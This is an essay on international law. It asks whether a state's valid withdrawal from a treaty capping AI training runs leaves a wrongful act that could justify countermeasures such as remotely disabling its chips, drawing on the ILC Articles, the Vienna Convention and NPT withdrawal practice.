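# Whether a State's Lawful Withdrawal from an AI Treaty Leaves a Wrongful Act to Answer with Countermeasures

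## The rule on countermeasures and a scenario to test it

State responsibility is the branch of international law that sets out when a state has breached an obligation to another state, what it then owes, and how other states may respond. International law has no police force and, for most disputes, no court that both sides must attend, so states rely partly on self-help. A state that has been wronged may, within limits, break an obligation it owes to the wrongdoer in order to make that state stop or make amends. Lawyers call this a countermeasure.

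The usual starting point is the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts ("the Articles"), which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in August 2001. Articles 49 to 54 allow countermeasures only in response to a wrongful act, and it is less obvious whether there is one when a State leaves a treaty.

A treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) could test the requirement that countermeasures respond to a wrongful act. Suppose a state joins a treaty that limits the training of AI systems, later withdraws under its exit clause, and then trains systems beyond those limits. Another state can switch off the first state's AI chips remotely and wants to do so. If the withdrawal was valid, the first state may have done nothing wrongful, in which case the law of countermeasures would not excuse the shutdown.

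### What makes an act wrongful

Under Article 2 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001), a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an act or failure to act is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations. Article 1 makes the state responsible for every such act. Neither article mentions damage, bad intentions or danger. A state can badly frighten or even hurt its neighbours without committing an internationally wrongful act if it owed them no duty to behave otherwise.

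Attribution is easy when a ministry or an army acts, because Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ as the state's own. It is harder when a private company acts. The company's conduct counts as the state's under Article 8 if the company in fact acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and under Article 11 if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

Under Article 13, a state's act breaches an obligation only if the obligation binds the state when the act occurs. If a state's withdrawal from the treaty takes effect overnight, a training run the next day does not breach the treaty, even if the same run would have done so the day before. It would be wrongful only if some other obligation forbade it.

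The Articles leave the question of when a withdrawal takes effect to the law of treaties, as the Commission explained in its general commentary, which the United Nations reprinted in *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012). The main text of that law is the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (the Vienna Convention). In 1990, the arbitrators in the *Rainbow Warrior* dispute between New Zealand and France likewise used treaty law to decide whether the treaty was still in force, and the law of responsibility to decide the consequences of any breach committed while it was. A legal adviser assessing a withdrawal has to answer both questions in that order.

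A state that commits a wrongful act, called the responsible state, must stop the act if it is continuing and make reparation for the injury. Under Article 29, it also remains bound by the original obligation. A countermeasure may enforce only the duties to stop and to repair. It cannot be used to obtain better terms that the responsible state never agreed to, such as a promise to rejoin a treaty it was free to leave.

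### How a countermeasure differs from retorsion and from suspending a treaty

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that an injured state uses to press a responsible state to stop a breach or repair it. The injured state is the one whose own rights the breach infringed; Article 42 has the full test. For example, State A owes State B an obligation, B commits a wrongful act that injures A, and A stops performing that obligation in response. Ordinarily A would also be in breach. Article 22 removes the wrongfulness of A's conduct, but only as against B and only while A meets the conditions in Articles 49 to 54. A third state whose own rights suffer from the measure can still complain.

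A's obligation remains in force throughout. In the commentary reprinted by the United Nations, the Commission described excuses of this kind as operating "as a shield rather than a sword". The excuse lasts only as long as the reason for it, so A must resume performance when B complies.

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaches no obligation. *Countermeasures*, the chapter of the Commission's commentary on Articles 49 to 54, gives examples that include embargoes, limits on diplomatic contact and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. The Articles do not cover such acts, whatever their motive, and a state needs no prior wrong to justify them. Whether an act is retorsion therefore depends on the acting state's obligations. An embargo between two states with no trade agreement is retorsion, but it may be a breach if they have one.

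Remote shutdown means disabling AI chips in another state without physical force, either by sending a signal or by withholding an authorisation. Here too, the inquiry into prior wrongful acts is necessary only if the shutdown breaches a duty. A state that declines to renew a software licence it never undertook to renew can fairly claim that its act is merely unfriendly, but that claim is harder to make for a state that sends a command to halt working machines on another's territory.

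Article 60 of the Vienna Convention provides a separate remedy, allowing a party to terminate or suspend a treaty because of another party's material breach. Suspending the treaty also suspends the duties under it, so non-performance needs no excuse, whereas a countermeasure leaves the duty in force and excuses a temporary failure to perform it.

Article 60 is of limited help to a state thinking of disabling chips. It could release A from its promises under the AI treaty, but not from duties to B that come from elsewhere, such as a trade agreement or the general rules protecting a state's territory and internal affairs. And after B validly withdraws, the two states have no relationship under the AI treaty left to suspend.

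### Acting on a mistaken view of the law

Suppose A honestly but mistakenly believes that B has committed a wrongful act. Under the Commission's *Countermeasures*, a state that resorts to countermeasures on its own assessment acts at its own risk, and may itself incur responsibility if the assessment was incorrect. The Commission rejected the view that the 1978 *Air Service Agreement* arbitration between the United States and France supports a good-faith standard. Some readers had based that view on the arbitrators' remark that each state establishes its own legal situation for itself, but the arbitrators went on to hold that France was in breach, and never decided that a mistaken belief would have been enough.

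A state complaining of a breach normally bears the burden of proving it, but a state that admits non-performance and pleads an excuse must prove the excuse. If A disables B's chips, B complains, and A pleads countermeasures, A must prove that B committed an earlier wrongful act.

In *Corn Products International v. Mexico* (2008), a company challenged a Mexican tax under the North American Free Trade Agreement, and Mexico replied that the tax was a countermeasure against earlier breaches by the United States. The tribunal called a prior violation "an absolute precondition". Since the United States was not a party to the proceedings, the tribunal had no jurisdiction to determine whether it had committed one, and so could not uphold the defence. (Mexico also lost on a separate ground, that the company had rights of its own which a measure against the United States could not take away.) A state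 may therefore have good reason to believe that a breach occurred and still lose because it has no forum in which to prove it.

### The six provisions in brief

- Article 49: an injured state may act only against the responsible state, only to induce it to stop and repair, and as far as possible in a way that allows normal performance to resume.
- Article 50: no countermeasure may involve force or override fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals, peremptory norms (rules that states cannot set aside even by treaty), dispute-settlement duties or diplomatic inviolability.
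- Article 51: the measure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake.
- Article 52: the injured state must first demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, with an exception for urgent measures, and must hold off once the wrong has ceased and a court with binding powers has the case.
- Article 53: countermeasures must end once the responsible state has complied with its duties to stop and repair.
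- Article 54: the Articles leave open what lawful measures states other than the injured one may take.

All six are default rules, and under Article 55 states can agree on different ones. An AI treaty could rule out countermeasures against breaches of it, or require authorisation first, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) does before a member may suspend trade concessions.

### The legal standing of the Articles

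The Articles are not a treaty, so their force depends on how far they record customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them in the belief that the law requires it. The Commission described its work as "codification and progressive development", which means that some provisions record existing law and others go beyond it, but the text does not mark which are which.

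The UN General Assembly has never decided whether the Articles should become a convention. In December 2001 it took note of them, annexed them to a resolution and commended them to governments, and it commended them again in 2004, 2007 and 2010. At its session in late 2025 it was supposed to examine the question with a view to a decision. According to the United Nations' summary of that debate, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, a working group under Pedro Sloboda of Brazil met three times, and delegations split much as before.

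Supporters of a convention wanted legal certainty and safeguards against abuse, including procedures for settling disputes. Opponents feared that negotiation would upset the balance of a text that courts already use. A middle group suggested a declaration or resolution. The Sixth Committee, the Assembly's legal committee, adopted a draft resolution without a vote on 21 November 2025. The full Assembly adopted it on 15 December as resolution 80/159, according to the United Nations' list of *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*. The resolution again commends the Articles to governments and puts the question of a convention back on the agenda for 2028.

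Courts have been less hesitant. The United Nations counted 154 instances up to January 2010 in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the Articles or the commentaries. On countermeasures, the International Court of Justice relied on an earlier draft of these provisions in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case of 1997, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body treated Article 51 as a recognised principle of customary international law.

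Many governments have expressed similar views. Australia, also speaking for Canada and New Zealand, said in 2019 that governments and international bodies view the Articles as reflecting customary law, according to a United Nations meeting record. The United Kingdom, in its statement *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), ranked them among the Commission's most important achievements, though this praise does not amount to an endorsement of every provision. Switzerland (2025) went further than the Articles, arguing that customary law has developed since 2001 to permit collective countermeasures, at least for breaches of obligations owed to the international community as a whole.

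Some states dispute particular conditions on countermeasures. In written comments before the text was final, the United States objected that several of the limits did not reflect custom. The Appellate Body later noted that the United States had accepted proportionality as a customary rule. The United Kingdom and Israel, in statements about cyber operations, have each denied that a state must always give notice before taking countermeasures. An adviser should therefore treat the procedural steps in Article 52 as contestable.

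The requirement of a prior wrongful act is much better established than the requirement of notice, so doubts about notice are no reason to think a state could take countermeasures without a prior wrongful act. The wrongful-act requirement is also older than the Articles. At the 1930 Hague conference on codifying international law, every state that addressed the point called a prior wrongful act indispensable for reprisals, as countermeasures were then known.

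### Naulilaa, 1928

The classic authority on the point is an arbitration between Portugal and Germany over events in southern Africa early in the First World War, when Portugal was still neutral. In October 1914 a small German party from German South West Africa, now Namibia, crossed into Portuguese Angola and came to the frontier post of Naulilaa. The two sides misunderstood each other, partly because the interpreter was poor. During an argument a Portuguese officer seized the bridle of a German official's horse, and the official struck him. A German drew a pistol. The Portuguese officer ordered his men to fire, and they killed the official and two German officers.

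The German colonial authorities sent troops into Angola without approaching the Portuguese government. The troops attacked a series of frontier posts and destroyed the fort at Naulilaa. When Portugal later claimed compensation, Germany argued that the attacks were lawful reprisals for the three deaths.

The tribunal rejected the defence in its award of July 1928. Its main reason was that a reprisal must respond to a breach of international law, and Portugal had breached no obligation to Germany. The deaths resulted from a chain of misunderstandings at a remote post, where an officer who thought he was in danger gave an order to shoot.

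The arbitrators gave two further grounds, both assuming for the sake of argument that a wrongful act had occurred. Germany had used force without first asking Portugal for redress, and its attacks far exceeded the incident that prompted them. On the second ground, the tribunal applied the rule that the law condemns reprisals "out of all proportion to the act motivating them", as quoted in *Countermeasures*, and did not demand close equivalence. Articles 51 and 52 now contain developed versions of both grounds.

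The Naulilaa award is still useful on whether there was a wrongful act to answer, but not on what a state may do in response, because Germany's reprisals were armed attacks, which Article 50 now excludes from countermeasures. The Portuguese had killed three men and Germany had a real grievance, yet the tribunal found nothing that could justify a reprisal. A state alarmed by its neighbour's AI programme would start from a weaker position, with a risk of harm and perhaps no harm yet. The shooting at Naulilaa was close to an accident, whereas a state that leaves a treaty to train a system the treaty forbids acts deliberately, but even a deliberate act is not wrongful unless it breaches an obligation.

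### Where remote shutdown comes from

No treaty limiting AI training exists. The most detailed public draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. It sets out a full agreement, with commentary, for a coalition led by the United States and China.

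The MIRI draft regulates training runs by the amount of computation they use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. It prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, so the proposed limit is slightly below the amount used for a model near the state of the art in 2025.

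Article VII of the MIRI draft covers how states' chip use is verified. Its first paragraph lists methods inspectors may use, including in-person visits, tamper-proof cameras, power and heat measurements, and reruns of declared workloads. Subparagraph (d) adds on-chip mechanisms, including "remote deactivation capabilities that allow the Executive Council to disable chips" when it cannot verify compliance.

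The draft gives the power to order a shutdown to the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, and not to any single state. The Council's first members are the United States and China. The trigger is a failure of verification, which need not involve a breach. Most importantly, the parties would have agreed to the arrangement in advance, so while a state remains a party, a shutdown under subparagraph (d) needs no justification under the law of countermeasures. The difficulty starts when a state leaves and its consent ends, but its hardware can still receive the shutdown command.

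The technology is also immature. Scher and colleagues think security weaknesses in current chips would let their owners get round remote monitoring. Until something better exists, they would rely on on-site inspectors or on powering chips down. Drawing on a 2024 study by Aarne and others, they estimate that developing mechanisms that could withstand a capable state would take two to five years, plus time to build or retrofit the chips.

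A research institute's draft is not binding, and government activity on chip controls has had a narrower aim. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the United States Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. That would help a government find a chip but would not let it turn the chip off.

### An invented scenario in four versions

The following facts are invented. States A and B are parties to a treaty that caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and lets any party leave on 12 months' notice. The treaty still binds a party during its notice period. B has 100,000 AI chips, which A can disable remotely. The treaty does not entitle A to do so unilaterally, and the scenario assumes that a shutdown would breach some duty A owes B. Otherwise it would be retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. In every version of the scenario, B gives notice on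 1 January 2030, so a withdrawal that follows the treaty's terms takes effect on 1 January 2031.

| Version | What B does | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Complies until its exit, then starts a 10^25 FLOP run on 2 January 2031 | Nothing further |
| Case 2 | As in Case 1, except that it also carried out a secret 10^25 FLOP run on 20,000 chips in June 2030 | A discovers the secret run in February 2031 |
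| Case 3 | Declares its exit effective at once and starts a 10^25 FLOP run in February 2030 | B claims that the treaty no longer binds it |
| Case 4 | As in Case 1 | A company in B uses the new system against hospitals in A, and B ignores A's warnings |

Each run is ten times the treaty's limit. The run that begins in January 2031 poses the same technical danger in Cases 1, 2 and 4, and A may want to stop it just as much in all three. These cases differ in the possible grounds for claiming that B acted wrongfully. Case 1 has no obvious grounds, Case 2 has a hidden breach during the notice period, and Case 4 has an attack by a company. In Case 3, the run itself takes place about eleven months before a regular exit could have taken effect.

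Time is short in all of these cases. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chips they use as a yardstick, would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP at half their theoretical capacity. If B's chips are of that class and stay as efficient when very many work together, 20,000 would complete the secret run of Case 2 in just under six days. All 100,000 would complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about 28 hours. Real runs would take longer, but B could easily finish training the new system before A drafts its first letter of protest.

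## Checking that the withdrawal was valid

Before A looks for a breach that survived B's exit, it should check that B has validly left. If the withdrawal failed, B is still a party, and a 10^25 FLOP run breaches the treaty's cap on training. An adviser would check whether the treaty lets a party leave, then whether B gave proper notice, and then whether it gave any required reasons.

### Whether there is a right to leave

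Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a party may withdraw from a treaty only as the treaty or the Convention provides. Article 54 lets it either follow the treaty's own exit terms or obtain the consent of all the other parties. States may write whatever exit terms they like, but a state that joins a treaty also accepts any conditions the text places on leaving, as Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties*. An attempt to leave that ignores those conditions has no effect. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the state must also leave the whole treaty, so B could not drop the training cap and keep its vote in the treaty's governing body.

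Under Article 56, a party to a treaty with no exit clause is presumed to have no right to withdraw, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, the departing state must give at least 12 months' notice.

Helfer describes Article 56 as an uneasy compromise within the International Law Commission. Humphrey Waldock, one of the Commission's rapporteurs, had proposed sorting treaties by type, so that States could leave some, such as commercial treaties and treaties for technical cooperation in scientific matters, while treaties of peace or disarmament would continue indefinitely. His lists divided the Commission, and the final text refers instead to what the parties intended and to the nature of the treaty. An AI treaty could have gone on either list. B would call it scientific cooperation and A would call it disarmament. A would have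 the better argument if the treaty mainly banned large training runs.

North Korea tested the presumption in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, concluded that no party could withdraw. It reasoned that the omission was deliberate, because negotiators of the same period had put exit clauses into other human rights treaties. It also reasoned that the rights belong to the people living in a state's territory, so a government cannot take them away by leaving. The UN Secretary-General also rejected the withdrawal, but on the ground that every other party would have to consent.

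The treaty in the scenario lets any party leave on 12 months' notice, so B has the right to withdraw. A different treaty limiting AI might deliberately omit a withdrawal clause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, favours including one largely because a state outside the agreement might catch up with its members, but would leave it out if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Without the clause, B would have to persuade the other parties that Article 56 gave it an implied right to withdraw, and it would probably fail.

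### Notice: form, recipients and length

The check starts with the treaty's own terms. The exit clauses of the NPT, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention and the MIRI draft state the grounds for withdrawal in almost the same words, but their procedures differ.

| | NPT, Article X | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XVI | MIRI draft, Article XV(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events have jeopardised the state's supreme interests | The same | The same |
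| Notice period | Three months | 90 days | 12 months |
| Who must receive notice | All other parties and the UN Security Council | All other parties, the Convention's Executive Council, the depositary (which keeps the treaty's official records) and the Security Council | The Coalition Technical Body, which runs verification |
| Statement of reasons | Required | Required | Not required |

The MIRI draft has the longest notice period and the weakest requirements for what the notice must contain. A departing state does not have to explain its decision or write to the other parties. This gap is odd, because Scher and colleagues believe that an agreement on superintelligence "needs barriers to withdrawal". If a departing state had to give its reasons in writing, the other parties could test them, and the draft could easily require this by adopting the NPT's wording.

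The drafters put their barrier to withdrawal in Article XV(3) instead. During the 12-month notice period, the departing state must cooperate in certifying that it will be unable to train or deploy prohibited systems after it leaves. It must also hand its large chip clusters over to approved control or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. The text does not expressly make withdrawal conditional on these steps. A state that kept its chips would therefore be in breach during the notice period, but it could argue that its withdrawal still took effect when the period ended. Drafters who want such a breach to prevent withdrawal should say so expressly.

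The Vienna Convention sets out its own procedure for withdrawal in Articles 65 to 68. This procedure is mainly for a state that relies on a ground in the Convention itself, such as another party's material breach or a fundamental change of circumstances, and less for a state that uses the AI treaty's exit clause.

- Article 65: the state must tell the other parties what it proposes to do and why, and must wait at least three months for objections except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement.
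- Article 66: if they find no solution within 12 months, a party may start a conciliation procedure. Disputes over peremptory norms can go to the International Court of Justice.
- Article 67: the notice must be in writing, and a formal instrument must carry out the withdrawal. If someone other than the head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs that instrument, the other parties may ask for proof of authority.
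- Article 68: the state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect.

These articles are still a useful guide when a state relies on an exit clause that is silent on form. A minister's speech or a social media post announcing B's withdrawal would not start the 12-month notice period. A state also cannot shorten that period because it is in a hurry. Hungary tried to end a dam treaty with Czechoslovakia on six days' notice and failed.

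Writers on AI agreements disagree about how long the notice period should be. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that state. The fastest frontier data centre build to date took around four months, and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Finke uses these figures to arrive at a notice period of four months. That is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010, so it would be fairly short but not rare. The NPT requires only three months, while the Outer Space Treaty requires a year and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two.

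Finke's estimate reflects the position of a member that may need to withdraw. For a state in A's position, a longer notice period is safer because the cap binds B until the period ends. If B started building a data centre on the day it gave notice and finished it in four months, under a 12-month clause it would have to wait another eight months before it could lawfully use the site for a run above the cap. Under Finke's clause, it could start the run as soon as the site was finished.

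Construction time matters less once a state has installed its chips. B already has 100,000 of them and could finish its run in little more than a day, so 12 months' notice gives A time to negotiate and prepare but does not slow the run. Finke also assumes that members cannot switch off each other's chips, and so does not consider how a notice period should work between states that can.

### Who judges the reasons

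The scenario's treaty requires only notice. A real treaty might well follow the NPT, as the MIRI draft does, and require a withdrawing state to give its reasons. If B gave reasons, A would then want to know whether it can challenge them.

*Going, Going, Gone?* (Evans 2021) examines the three conditions for withdrawal in Article X of the NPT: there must be extraordinary events, they must relate to the treaty's subject matter, and they must have jeopardised the departing state's supreme interests. The treaty defines none of these terms, and the negotiating record does little to narrow them. During the negotiations, many states suggested that another party's failure to keep its side of the bargain could be reason enough to withdraw, even though such a failure is foreseeable.

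The words that introduce the conditions are more important. A party to the NPT may withdraw "if it decides" that they are met, and its notice must describe the events "it regards" as having put its interests in danger. *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (Joyner, 2012) argues that this wording leaves the whole assessment to the departing state, so other states and the Security Council may criticise its judgement but cannot overrule it. The United States took the same view in a 2007 working paper, arguing that the NPT "conveys no power to stop withdrawal from taking effect" on the ground that others find the reasons frivolous.

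Joyner and Evans both accept one limit, the general duty in Article 26 of the Vienna Convention to perform treaties in good faith. Here, it means the departing state's stated reasons must be sincere and not a pretext. Lawyers sometimes make a similar point through the idea of abuse of rights, the use of a legal right for a purpose it was never meant to serve. Evans considers the good-faith limit weak in law, though useful in politics. A state that points to real events it plainly fears will find more acceptance than one that offers feeble excuses.

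Bunn and Timerbaev helped negotiate the NPT, for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively. In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005), they argue that the right to leave is "qualified" and that the Security Council and the other parties may judge whether a State's reasons are good enough. They cite the history of the withdrawal clause as evidence.

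The wording goes back to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Britain and the United States had brought a draft to Moscow that listed specific grounds for leaving, such as a violation by another party or a nuclear test by a state outside the treaty. It also allowed a departing state to call a conference of the parties to assess the situation. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any country could leave a treaty that had become contrary to its supreme interests. He also wanted to avoid any hint that the clause was aimed at China. The negotiators settled on the vaguer "extraordinary events" and left out the conference. When American and Soviet officials reused the clause for the NPT a few years later, they added requirements that the departing state notify the Security Council and state its reasons.

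Brazil asked why the Council should be involved in withdrawals from a treaty. The Soviet delegate answered that the Council was responsible for peace and security and could do its job better if it heard the reasons from the withdrawing state. Bunn and Timerbaev also quote Egypt's view that withdrawal should not be a matter of "absolute discretionary power", although their footnote dates the remark to March 1966, before the wording of the NPT clause was final.

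This history shows that the negotiators wanted a departing state to face questions. It is weaker evidence that they gave anyone the power to declare an exit void. The proposed conference was the only mechanism that would have brought the parties together to assess a withdrawal, and it had been dropped by 1963. Bunn and Timerbaev base their account of what the Council may do on its authority under the UN Charter over threats to the peace. The Council has that authority over any state, whether or not it belongs to the NPT, and Joyner's reading doesn't affect it. A has no comparable authority. It would need to show that B's poor reasons left B bound by the treaty, and Joyner's argument is stronger on that point because the text is hard to read as giving the decision to anyone but the departing state.

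The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty supports him. That treaty limited defences against long-range missiles and had a similar withdrawal clause, which required six months' notice. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States was leaving because the treaty hindered it from developing defences against terrorists and rogue states. He pointed to no single extraordinary event. Joyner found no state, Russia included, that questioned whether the reasons were valid or whether the United States had the right to decide for itself. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

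The United States left the ABM Treaty to build what the treaty forbade, and said so openly. So wanting to do what a treaty forbids is not in itself bad faith. If B leaves an AI treaty because it wants to train larger systems and believes its security depends on them, its reasons are sincere, even if they alarm A. It would be different if B invented a foreign AI attack to justify leaving. Even then, A would have to prove that B invented the attack, and it is unsettled whether the lie would void the withdrawal or only add a breach of good faith.

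### North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT

North Korea is the only state that has used the NPT's exit clause, and the flaws in how it did so raise nearly every question in this area. It joined the treaty in 1985 and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. The inspectors soon concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported, and asked to see other sites nearby, but North Korea refused. The IAEA's board supported the inspectors, and on 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving. It cited Team Spirit, a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and alleged that the inspectors were not impartial.

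In a joint statement, Britain, Russia and the United States questioned whether North Korea's stated reasons were extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty. On 11 May the Security Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider but did not examine its reasons. According to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*, most Council members appeared ready to go further and demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but China would not agree.

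North Korea then held talks with the United States. On 11 June 1993, a day before its withdrawal was due to take effect, it announced that it was suspending the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. It then claimed a "unique status" under the treaty and denied that it had to let the inspectors do their work. In 1994 it made a deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, which froze its plutonium programme for most of the next decade.

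The deal collapsed after October 2002, when American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret nuclear weapons programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it lifted the suspension of its withdrawal and claimed that the withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that all but one day of the three months' notice had already run in 1993.

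That calculation is hard to defend. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but does not provide for suspending the notice period and resuming it ten years later. Evans explains that the notice period gives the other parties time to try to change the departing state's mind and to prepare for its absence, and one day was not enough for either. It makes more sense to treat the 1993 suspension as a revocation and the 2003 announcement as a new notice, which needed its own full three months.

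Masahiko Asada, a Japanese scholar of arms control law, concluded that North Korea left the NPT on 10 April 2003, three months after its second withdrawal announcement, and Joyner adopts that conclusion. By 2005 even Bunn and Timerbaev no longer argued that the notice was too short, since far more than three months had passed. They still held that North Korea's reasons for withdrawing were inadequate in both 1993 and 2003.

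Governments have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid. In April 2003 the Security Council only expressed concern. It acted after North Korea tested nuclear weapons, deploring the withdrawal in Resolution 1718 of 2006 and Resolution 1874 of 2009. In 2009 it also demanded that North Korea retract its announcement and return to the treaty "at an early date". Evans takes the demand to return as implicit acceptance that North Korea had left. But a state can retract a notice of withdrawal only before it takes effect, so the demand to retract suggests that North Korea was still a party. The Council may have preferred to leave the question open.

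Other statements are no clearer. In 2005 the G8 group of leading economies called on North Korea to return to full compliance with the NPT, which Bunn and Timerbaev took to imply that it was still a member. Finke writes that the United States and other states now consider North Korea in violation of the treaty. He also writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, a firmer position than any in the resolutions Evans describes.

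The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after a nuclear test, not for the withdrawal itself. It used its powers over threats to the peace, which do not depend on a breach of any treaty. A state that wants to take countermeasures on its own has to find a breach, and after more than 20 years there is still no agreement on whether North Korea's withdrawal in 2003 involved one.

### More recent practice

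Withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, show more clearly how states react to an exit that follows the rules. Article 20 lets a party leave on six months' notice, provided it explains its reasons in full to the other parties, the depositary and the Security Council. If the party is at war when the six months end, it cannot leave until the war is over.

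Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They cited the threat from Russia, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Other governments and humanitarian organisations criticised them for weakening the ban, but mainly on policy grounds, since the convention plainly gave the five states a right to leave.

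Ukraine could not do the same, because a withdrawal would not have taken effect while it was at war. In July 2025 it instead informed the United Nations that it was suspending the operation of the convention. Several parties objected that the convention does not allow this. They were claiming that Ukraine was still legally bound, which nobody could sensibly claim about Finland once its six months were up. Ukraine and the withdrawing states faced the same threat and wanted the same weapons, but their legal positions differed because of the exit clause.

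Iran has threatened for years to leave the NPT. Its officials raised the possibility after the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018, and in January 2020 they said Iran might leave if the other parties to the deal referred it to the Security Council. Evans argues that Iran's grounds would be easier to defend than those of North Korea or the United States in the earlier cases. Iran could surely have presented the Israeli and American bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025 as an extraordinary event. But as of July 2026, according to Finke, no state other than North Korea had invoked Article X. Iran's threats were not notice of withdrawal, so it remained bound by the treaty and kept its right to leave on three months' notice.

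### Case 3: the exit that took effect too soon

In Case 3, the treaty requires 12 months' notice, but B declares on 1 January 2030 that it has left with immediate effect and starts its run in February. On Helfer's account of the law, a state that tries to leave without meeting the treaty's conditions remains a party and may be in breach if it stops performing. The cap therefore still applies to B, and its run exceeds that cap.

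B's lawyers could cite Asada, who argued that the NPT's notice rules are procedural obligations and not conditions of a valid withdrawal, so a state that disregards them owes some form of reparation but has still left. He compared them with the duty to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. States often fail to report, and nobody thinks that this alone turns self-defence into aggression. Frederic Kirgis, an American international lawyer, similarly argued that the NPT frames the three months' notice as a promise and not as a condition. Joyner and Evans find the argument persuasive.

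Asada's analysis helps B less than it seems to. He was mainly concerned with notices that did not reach every party or did not give full reasons. He dated North Korea's withdrawal by counting three months from the announcement, rather than accepting the day North Korea had chosen. By the same method, B's exit would take effect on 1 January 2031, and the February run would fall about eleven months too early.

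Kirgis's argument, taken to its limit, would let B leave on the day it chose. But B would still have broken its promise to give 12 months' notice, and Joyner accepts that a state remains responsible for such a breach after it has left. A could then complain only about the missing notice, not the run itself. It could still argue that proper reparation means putting the parties where they would have been had B given notice, with no run above the cap before 2031. That is a weaker basis for disabling chips than a direct breach of the cap, so A should plead it only in the alternative.

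B might also plead a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention instead of relying on the exit clause. Finke finds it hard to predict what would qualify in an AI agreement, but suggests that one likely scenario is a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. The plea is notoriously hard to establish because the parties must not have foreseen the change, and the drafters of an AI treaty would almost certainly have foreseen rivals outside it. Even if the plea succeeded, it would not justify the February run. Article 65 normally requires three months' notice for such a claim, so B could not have acted on it before April, and A would have objected by then. B could plead special urgency to shorten the wait, but it would still have to prove the change of circumstances.

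The February run therefore breaches the treaty and is a wrongful act. A should object in writing as soon as B announces its immediate exit, and state that it regards B as bound until at least 1 January 2031. The parties can waive the conditions of an exit clause, so if A stayed silent, B could argue that A had waived them.

### Cases 1, 2 and 4: a valid exit

In the other three versions B waits the full 12 months, so its withdrawal takes effect on 1 January 2031. Starting its run the next morning does not affect the withdrawal's validity, because an exit clause sets a fixed period so that everyone knows the day on which the duties end. B's evident purpose does not affect validity either, because the treaty does not require a State to give reasons for leaving. Even under the NPT's wording, a sincere belief that B's security required larger systems would probably have been enough.

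Case 2 is harder because B carried out a secret run in June 2030, while the treaty still bound it. A might argue that a state in breach cannot use the exit clause. Germany proposed such a rule for the NPT in 2004, and Bunn and Rhinelander urged the treaty's members to recommend it to the Security Council. The members met in 2005 but could not agree on any substantive conclusions. The proposal would hardly have been necessary if the law already barred a state in breach from withdrawing, and nothing in the scenario's treaty bars it. The secret run was a breach when it happened, but it did not cancel B's notice.

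In Case 4, the company attacks hospitals after B has left the treaty. B may be responsible for the attack, but a later event cannot undo a withdrawal that has already taken effect.

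## Breaches and treaty duties that outlast the exit

In Cases 1, 2 and 4, B ceased to be a party on 1 January 2031. A can complain under the treaty about the run B started the next day only if a treaty duty still bound B after its exit. Its complaint about the secret run of June 2030 depends on whether B is still responsible for that breach after leaving. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention is the starting point for both questions.

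### What an exit ends and what it leaves in place

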